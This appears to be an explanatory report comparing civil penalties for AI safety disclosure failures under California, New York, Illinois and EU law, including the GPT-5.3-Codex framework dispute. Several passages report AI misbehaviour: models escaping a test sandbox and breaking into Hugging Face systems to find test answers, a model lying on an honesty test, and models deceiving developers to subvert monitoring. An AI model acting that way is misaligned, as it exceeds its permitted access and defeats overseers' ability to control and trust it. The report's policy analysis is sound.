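# Civil penalties for failing to publish AI safety documents: design, enforcement and deterrence

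## What must be published or filed, and under which laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish or file documents about catastrophic risk. Developers that fail to do so can face civil penalties. The laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties, though European developers must provide most of their documents to a regulator and only a small part to the public.

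None of the state laws sets a technical safety standard. A developer chooses its own methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, writes them down, and must then follow them. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It acted because not every developer reported consistently or fully enough.

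### The kinds of sanction

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. The state ordinarily needs to show only that the violation more likely than not occurred. A criminal fine requires a conviction, for which prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Damages go to the victim and are based on the victim's loss, so a developer that never publishes its safety framework owes none if nobody is harmed, but a court can still impose a civil penalty. An administrative fine also goes to the state, but a regulator imposes it by its own decision, and the company must go to court if it wants that decision reviewed.

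In all three states, the main sanction for a missing or false document is a civil penalty, which the state's attorney general sues to collect. The maximum is $1 million to $3 million per violation. Legislators in New York and Illinois also specified that their acts give private persons no right to sue over a violation.

Those two states also have a smaller sanction for developers that do not file an ownership statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the supervising agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Both statutes call this a "civil penalty", but it works as an administrative fine. The European fines are also administrative. The European Commission imposes them under Article 101 of the AI Act, and the Court of Justice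 of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase them.

### Which developers owe documents

Coverage in the three states depends on computing power and revenue. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a model with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can cross the line after the original training run has ended, as the law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

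Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and issue a basic transparency report. Only large frontier developers must produce the remaining documents, and the attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from them. A small company that trains a model above the threshold therefore has duties in three states but faces no civil penalty under these acts for breaching them.

The documents concern "catastrophic risk", which the three legislatures defined in nearly identical words. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful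 human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. California's act has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state.

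### The documents in turn

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must publish on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The regulator and the courts have yet to settle how much more a New York framework has to contain.

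A developer must publish a transparency report on its public website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did under its framework for that model. The report may form part of the "system card" or "model card" that many companies already publish with a new model. Only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

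All three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the main purpose is evaluation. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Separately, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets the alternative schedule and informs the agency in writing, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to it. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York regulator expects each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter.

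These summaries are confidential. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, in Illinois to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and in New York to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services. All three states exempt them from public-records requests.

Incident reports follow the same confidential route, and small frontier developers owe them as well. A "critical safety incident" can take any of four forms:

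- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

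The bodily harm requirement narrows the list of reportable incidents, so a theft of model weights that injures nobody is not reportable by itself. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public will get anonymised, aggregated information from annual reports, which state agencies must produce from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

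Only Illinois requires an audit. Each year, a large frontier developer will have to hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the framework and reporting duties. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of it on its website, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

New York and Illinois, but not California, require large frontier developers to file an ownership statement with the agency, which the statutes call a "disclosure statement". It lists the developer's business names, offices in the state, contact persons and principal owners, but contains no safety information. Principal owners are holders of 5 percent or more of a private company, or 50 percent or more of a publicly traded one. The developer also pays a share of the regulator's costs. Without a current statement,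 it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes hands or the details change. The agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which are missing.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. California does not require developers to send their frameworks to any agency, so state officials start with the same redacted copy as the public. New York's DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require developers to submit their frameworks.

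### The European counterpart

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models" and imposes stricter duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. A provider whose model reaches that level must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

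Article 53 contains the general duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) or to national authorities on request. It must also provide the necessary information to companies that build the model into their own products, and adopt a policy on copyright. The only document Article 53 requires it to publish is a summary of the content used for training, which matters mainly to copyright holders and contains little information about catastrophic risk.

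Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Of these duties, only incident reporting requires a filing. The other documents come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while providers that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way.

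The code's safety and security chapter calls for two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework corresponds to the American frontier AI framework, and signatories give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it. The Safety and Security Model Report covers a single model, as a transparency report does, but in far more depth. Signatories are to give it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. They are also to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, the deadline is five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

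All of this goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material. The European regulator should therefore know more about a model than any American agency does, but the European public has a right to less information than the American public. In practice this difference is smaller, because Europeans can also read the frameworks that companies post on their websites for California.

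### How the laws came about, and what binds now

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm as well as to publish safety protocols.
- 29 September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the original RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.
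- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, on the 6th according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) and on the 7th according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

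New York's amendment to the RAISE Act brought it close to California's law. According to Cooley, the first version prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an annual outside audit. The amended act drops both provisions and focuses on documents and reports, though a developer must still follow its own framework. Illinois later adopted the audit requirement but not the ban on deployment.

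Of the three states, only California had duties that were binding in late November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York's registration portal opened on 10 November. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it delays the framework and audit requirements, and only those, for large developers until 2028. The act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, risk summaries or incident reports, so those duties begin when it takes effect. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, could give the impression that every duty starts in 2028.

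| Document | Recipient | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Public | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | Public | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Agency | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report | Agency (in Illinois also the Attorney General) | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
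| Audit report | Public, agency and Attorney General, with redactions | No duty | No duty | Audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| Ownership statement | Agency | No duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In the European Union, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaching them. Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

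## Defining which failures are punishable

A developer can breach SB 53 without becoming liable to a penalty, because the California Legislature attached penalties to four listed failures and not to every breach of the act. In the State of California's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the act requires;
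- makes a false or misleading statement that section 22757.12(e) prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as section 22757.13 requires; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to a fixed maximum.

### California's clause, phrase by phrase

The clause covers only "a large frontier developer", so smaller developers face no penalty under it, even though they too owe transparency reports and incident reports. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company stays outside the clause until the January after it passes $500 million. The Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", although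 a company that has trained a model above the computing threshold is not obviously behind it. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices, may apply to a small developer.

The words "publish or transmit" cover both the public documents and the confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments. This part of the clause doesn't mention deadlines, so a developer that posts a transparency report a month after releasing a model could argue that it did not "fail to publish" one. The state has the stronger argument, because the act requires a report before or at deployment, a deadline without a penalty would achieve little, and the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. Developers can't make the same argument about incident reports, because the phrase "as required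 by" brings in the 15-day and 24-hour limits.

Because of the word "compliant", leaving out required content counts as a failure to publish, even if the document is on the developer's website. Without that word, a developer could avoid a penalty by posting a blank page with the right title. The developer must also publish its framework and transparency reports "clearly and conspicuously", so a link that readers cannot reasonably find might be a failure too.

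Compliance in this sense mostly means including every required item. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a framework. If a developer writes two vague sentences about securing model weights, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that they are too thin to count as a description. But the law doesn't exempt trivial gaps either. Read literally, the clause covers a report that omits the languages the model supports as well as one that omits the results of its risk assessment. The court considers how serious the omission is only when it sets the penalty.

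The penalty for false statements also applies outside the required documents. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their framework. A developer can violate this rule in a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislative committee.

The framework ground turns a company's promises into legal duties. Its wording covers even minor promises and those outside the ten required subjects, so the ground applies if a developer volunteers something extra in its framework and then fails to do it.

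Some duties have no matching penalty. For example, developers must review their frameworks annually and keep unredacted copies, but neither duty involves publishing or transmitting anything. A developer that destroyed its unredacted copies might escape the clause unless it had promised in its framework to keep them. SB 53's whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code, outside the chapter the clause covers, and employees enforce them through their own lawsuits.

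### Good faith and state of mind

The clause does not require that the developer intended the failure, knew about it or was careless, a standard known as strict liability. A company that forgets to send a quarterly summary is liable on the same terms as one that withholds it. The reason for the failure can still affect the amount of the penalty if the court regards deliberate concealment as more severe than an oversight.

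The prohibition on false statements does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. If a chief executive sincerely repeats a claim that the company's safety team has disproved, the statement is made in good faith but is probably not reasonable. The act does not specify which side must prove good faith and reasonableness.

The good-faith exception covers only the prohibition on false statements, not the duty to publish a "compliant document". If a transparency report contains an honest and reasonable mistake about the results of a risk assessment, the Attorney General could not penalise it as a false statement, but might argue that the wrong summary makes the report non-compliant. A court might well reject that argument, since it would make the exception much less useful for required documents.

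Knowledge also affects when an incident report is due. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that has not noticed an incident cannot miss the deadline. Under the reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois, a developer gains less by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion that an incident has occurred.

### What the state has to prove

The failures below run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

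| Failure | What the state must show | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Absent document | The developer owed it and did not publish or send it | The website, the agency's files, proof of revenue and training compute |
| Late document | The due date and the actual date | Release announcements, archived web pages, agency receipts |
| Incomplete document | A required item is missing | The document and the list in the statute |
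| Over-redacted document | The developer removed something without a permitted reason | The unredacted copy and expert evidence about the claimed secret |
| False statement | The statement was materially false or misleading, and the exception does not apply | Internal test results, messages and testimony |
| Framework not followed | What the framework required, that the occasion arose, and that the developer did not act | The framework, internal records and technical experts |

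The parties may dispute whether a document was due at all, and therefore whether it was late. A new transparency report is due for a "substantially modified" model, and developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Gallagher describes one such dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published for the watchdog group the Midas Project. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the group that the mode ran on the older model, that the existing evaluations applied, and that it had carried out additional ones before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been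 running on the new model all along. If so, the documentation was a week late. A prosecutor would need Google's internal records to determine which model the mode ran on and, if it was the older one, whether such a large gain in performance amounted to a substantial modification.

Redactions are harder still, because the state has to judge material it has not seen. Each redaction must be "necessary" for a purpose that SB 53 permits, and the Attorney General can start from the developer's published explanation. A developer that gives no explanation is easier to pursue than one that gives a plausible explanation for removing too much, because anyone reading the document can see that the explanation is missing.

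When a developer fails to report an incident, a required document is missing, but outsiders usually cannot tell when it was due. Even when an event is public, it may be unclear whether the developer had to report it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Without an injury, the state would probably have to rely on the deception category of reportable incident, which excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The models escaped during a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to elicit deception.

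A framework breach takes an extra step to prove, because the court has to decide what the developer promised before it can decide whether the developer kept the promise. However, the good-faith exception does not apply to breaches, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework can defeat a claim of false statement and still be in breach.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature copied California's grounds almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) covers the same four failures and also uses the term "compliant document". A document may need to contain more to be compliant in New York, where the act requires more detail in a framework. New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for any harm. That argument would do little for a company that published nothing, since the state does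 not have to prove harm, but it may help reduce the penalty when an incident has hurt someone.

Illinois adds a fifth ground, under which a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to obtain the required independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An unfavourable audit is not itself a ground for a penalty, but it could give the Attorney General evidence of a deficient document or a framework breach. The firm also describes a "safe harbor", as in California, for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The audit and framework grounds will have little use before 2028.

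Both states have a separate daily penalty for violations involving ownership statements, and in Illinois it also covers false information that the developer fails to correct. An ownership statement is a document that the developer must transmit, so failing to send one may also fall under the main penalty clause. A drafter who wants only the smaller daily penalty to apply should expressly exclude ownership statements from the main clause.

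Article 101 of the EU AI Act has a different structure. The European Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to supply a document or information that the Commission has requested, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested, such as restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market; or
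- fails to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

The Commission must therefore prove at least negligence. A provider that took proper care but still filed an incomplete document has a defence in Europe that a developer lacks in California. But the Commission can punish more kinds of conduct, including breaches of the duties in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so it can fine a provider for unsafe conduct even if the provider fully disclosed it. In the American states, the same conduct leads to a penalty under these acts only if it also breaks a promise in the developer's framework or meets one of the other grounds.

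Because the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, the Commission can fine a company for breaking a promise in its safety framework only by showing that the company also breached a duty in the AI Act. Even without a fine, a signatory that ignores its own framework loses much of the benefit of relying on the code to show compliance.

| Failure | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
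| Missing or deficient document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the Act requires the document |
| False statement to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate ground |
| Unreported incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| No independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong or incomplete answer to the regulator | No separate ground | No separate ground | No separate ground | Yes |
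| Failure to assess or mitigate risk | Only through the framework | Only through the framework | Only through the framework | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

European law lets a regulator fine a provider for carelessly giving a wrong answer without first proving the underlying breach, which helps when the regulator starts with little information. In the United States, a false answer to a state attorney general might count as a prohibited statement about catastrophic risk, but only if it is material and the good-faith exception does not apply. An incomplete answer is harder to punish under any of the state laws.

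### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework, a document in which the company sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group claimed that the model had reached a level that required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research.

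The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has columns for capability thresholds, associated risks and safeguards. At the "High" level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But OpenAI qualified the risk column, writing that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control over other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

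OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI launch to receive that label. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. It acknowledged that it monitored internal use asynchronously, without checking actions before they took effect, and wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. In a note, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

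OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its spokesperson, citing proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher, whose own group made the allegation.

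The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though not overwhelmingly. OpenAI put the safeguard in the requirements column and left the autonomy condition out of that column. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, it also listed a misalignment safeguards report as a response for any model at the High level. OpenAI can answer that safeguards are meant to reduce the risk listed beside them, and that the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy. The separate table is headed "potential response", and its entry may apply only to models that have long-range autonomy.

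Another passage in the framework weakens OpenAI's position. It lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a developer can make to argue that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. On that reading, a developer should demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI would then have needed good evidence, but it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

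To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to settle several further points, including whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI now identifies a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its frontier AI framework under California law. It published that document on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). But denying that the Preparedness Framework was binding in February would have been risky, because OpenAI would have had to point to another framework already on its website or admit that it had not published the one the act required from 1 January.

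It also matters whether OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, because the disputed safeguard concerns internal deployment and is not triggered by the public release. OpenAI described a large monitoring system that covered internal use of its Codex tools. This suggests extensive use, but an attorney general would want the usage records.

The claim that OpenAI made a false statement looks weaker than the claim that it breached its framework. OpenAI wrote at the start of the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which might mislead someone who read no further. But later in the card it disclosed the limits of its monitoring and how it interpreted the framework. Those disclosures support a defence of good faith and reasonableness, which SB 53 does not allow for a breach.

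The state gave no public answer. A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The statement gave other developers no indication of how the office interprets an ambiguous framework.

The argument resumed in July after the Hugging Face incident. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, so their conduct cannot establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. By then OpenAI had also adopted the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promises "appropriate" mitigations and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A breach of that wording is much harder to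 prove than a breach of a requirement tied to a named capability level. The company's separate promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development at the "Critical" level might no longer be enforceable as part of its statutory framework.

### Wording that would have settled it

Two small changes to SB 53 would have prevented much of the February dispute. The Legislature could require each developer to label one published document as its statutory framework and list any other documents that form part of it. It could also require developers to state each promise in one place, with the event that triggers it, the models it covers and the action that must follow. OpenAI would then have had to choose in advance between "High" and "High with long-range autonomy". Developers would mostly need to do some legal drafting, although they would also have to revise precise promises more often as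 models change.

A numerical threshold alone would not be enough, because a company could still dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. Gallagher reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

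Legislators could also direct courts to read an ambiguous promise against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. OpenAI's own description of its wording as ambiguous would then have largely decided the case against it. A developer chooses its words and can change them, which weakens the usual objection that people deserve clear warning before the state penalises them. OpenAI could have added its autonomy condition to the safeguards column before releasing the model. Legislators could also provide that clarifications count only once they appear in the framework itself, not in the system card for the product in question. Such strict rules would make the documents longer and more heavily qualified, and might lead developers to make weaker promises.

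Even if the framework had clearly required safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, somebody would still have had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it. A rule could require developers to apply the safeguards unless they have adequate tests showing that a capability is absent. Given what OpenAI wrote about its own tests, it would probably have had to apply them. The company would have had to build monitoring that could stop harmful actions as they happened, or limit internal use of the model until it had better tests. That would have been expensive, and the danger might not have existed.

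An agency could instead rule on such disputes before release. Gallagher points out that no independent body currently resolves them at that stage. An advance ruling would give developers certainty, but the state would need technical staff who could answer within the few weeks before a launch. A mistaken ruling in the developer's favour would also make a later penalty hard to justify.

SB 53 may be amended. OpenAI itself asked California in August 2026 to add rules to the law (Fortune, 2026). The company was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

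OpenAI labelled the model High as a precaution, and that label exposed the company to the allegation. If duties begin only when a developer declares that a model has reached a threshold, a cautious company takes on more legal risk than one that waits for proof. Legislators could avoid this by requiring safeguards whenever the developer's own tests cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, whether or not the developer applies the label. Some companies would then pay for safeguards that their models turn out not to need.

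## Setting the maximum penalty

After deciding which failures to punish, legislators have to set a maximum penalty for each. The court or the European Commission then chooses a penalty up to that maximum based on how serious the violation was, so many developers that break the law should pay less. The maximum matters most in serious cases. If a company in California deliberately hides the results of a risk assessment, a judge might think $50 million is the right penalty but can order no more than $1 million per violation.

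### Four ways to set a ceiling

California's SB 53 sets a fixed cap of $1 million per violation. The figure is public, and the Attorney General has to prove nothing about a developer's finances except that its revenue exceeds $500 million, the threshold for the penalty clause. But a company with $20 billion in revenue faces the same cap as one with just over $500 million. Inflation also reduces the value of a fixed cap unless legislators raise it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, provided for yearly inflation adjustments to the dollar amounts in its definitions. SB 53 has no such adjustment for its cap.

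New York and Illinois raise the maximum penalty from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for subsequent ones. The lower cap allows for the fact that a developer's first failure under a new law may come from a misunderstanding. After one penalty the developer knows what the state expects, so a second failure is harder to excuse. The higher cap also makes it less attractive to keep paying penalties instead of complying. How often it applies depends on what courts treat as a "subsequent" violation.

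A daily penalty suits a failure that the developer can end with one simple step, such as filing a form. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) applies one to ownership statements. The supervising office may charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The rate is fixed, so nobody has to argue about severity, and the total grows with each day of delay. Daily penalties work less well for false statements to the public, because customers may have bought the product and investors may have put in money before the company corrects a misleading claim about a model's safety.

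The last method sets the maximum as a percentage of either the company's turnover or its spending on the model. The European Union uses worldwide turnover. SB 1047 used the cost of the computing power that went into training the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. With a cost-based ceiling, the maximum rises with the size of the project that went wrong, and a company that also sells phones or advertising does not face a larger penalty because of those businesses.

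Development cost is a difficult basis for document penalties, though. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so if the developer never publishes a framework, the court has to decide which model's cost to use. The state can look up cloud prices, but only the developer knows how much computing power it used. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) points out, in discussing which companies the law should cover, that developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. The maximum penalty would then fall even though the danger stayed the same.

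### The ceilings compared

The table shows the maximum penalty under each law, also expressed as a percentage of revenue for two hypothetical companies, one with revenue of $500 million and one with $20 billion. The percentages are illustrative and do not estimate what any real developer would pay.

| Law | Maximum | At revenue of $500 million | At revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
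| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315: first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois: each subsequent violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| New York and Illinois: ownership statement | $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year | 0.073% | 0.0018% |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($15 million), or €15 million if that is more | 3% ($600 million) |

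The smaller company takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and the larger one in 26 minutes. The European ceiling is at least 15 times California's for the smaller company and 600 times for the larger one. A developer that ignored New York's ownership statement requirement would take almost three years to accumulate $1 million in daily charges.

The euro minimum affects the smaller company. Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million, so the minimum sets the ceiling for companies with turnover below that level. If a euro is worth more than a dollar, a company with $500 million in revenue falls below it, and its ceiling is €15 million, slightly more than the $15 million that equals 3% of its revenue.

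The Commission must calculate the ceiling from a company's turnover in the preceding financial year. AI developers and journalists often quote a "run rate" instead, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This figure is unaudited and, for a fast-growing company, can be far higher than the previous year's turnover. If a developer earned $5 billion last year and now has a run rate of $20 billion, its European ceiling is $150 million, not the $600 million that the run rate would imply.

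American and European ceilings apply to each violation separately, so a developer with several violations may owe more than the ceiling in total. How violations are counted can therefore matter as much as the ceiling itself. SB 53 sets no limit on the total. SB 1047 would have capped total penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and for operators of large computing clusters. A cluster operator would have faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one.

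#### Why 7 percent is the wrong figure

The AI Act's counterpart to California's $1 million maximum is the 3 percent ceiling in Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models that fail to document a model or report an incident. The Act's higher ceiling, €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, is in Article 99 and applies to practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, using the wrong article raises the maximum from $600 million to $1.4 billion.

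The European ceiling of 3 percent also covers failures to assess or reduce systemic risk, which the American acts do not penalise as such. Some of the gap between $1 million and $600 million therefore reflects this more serious conduct. The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine near 3 percent for a report that is a week late.

Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, for companies that give incorrect or misleading information to a national authority. Article 101 has no lower maximum for this violation, so a provider of a general-purpose model that misleads the Commission can be fined up to the full 3 percent of turnover. This may be because the Commission depends heavily on what these providers tell it.

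### How legislators arrived at the American sums

In New York, the maximum penalty fell steadily from tens of millions of dollars to $1 million. California legislators lowered the maximum for the worst conduct but raised it for simply failing to publish a document.

#### SB 1047 and the cost of computing power

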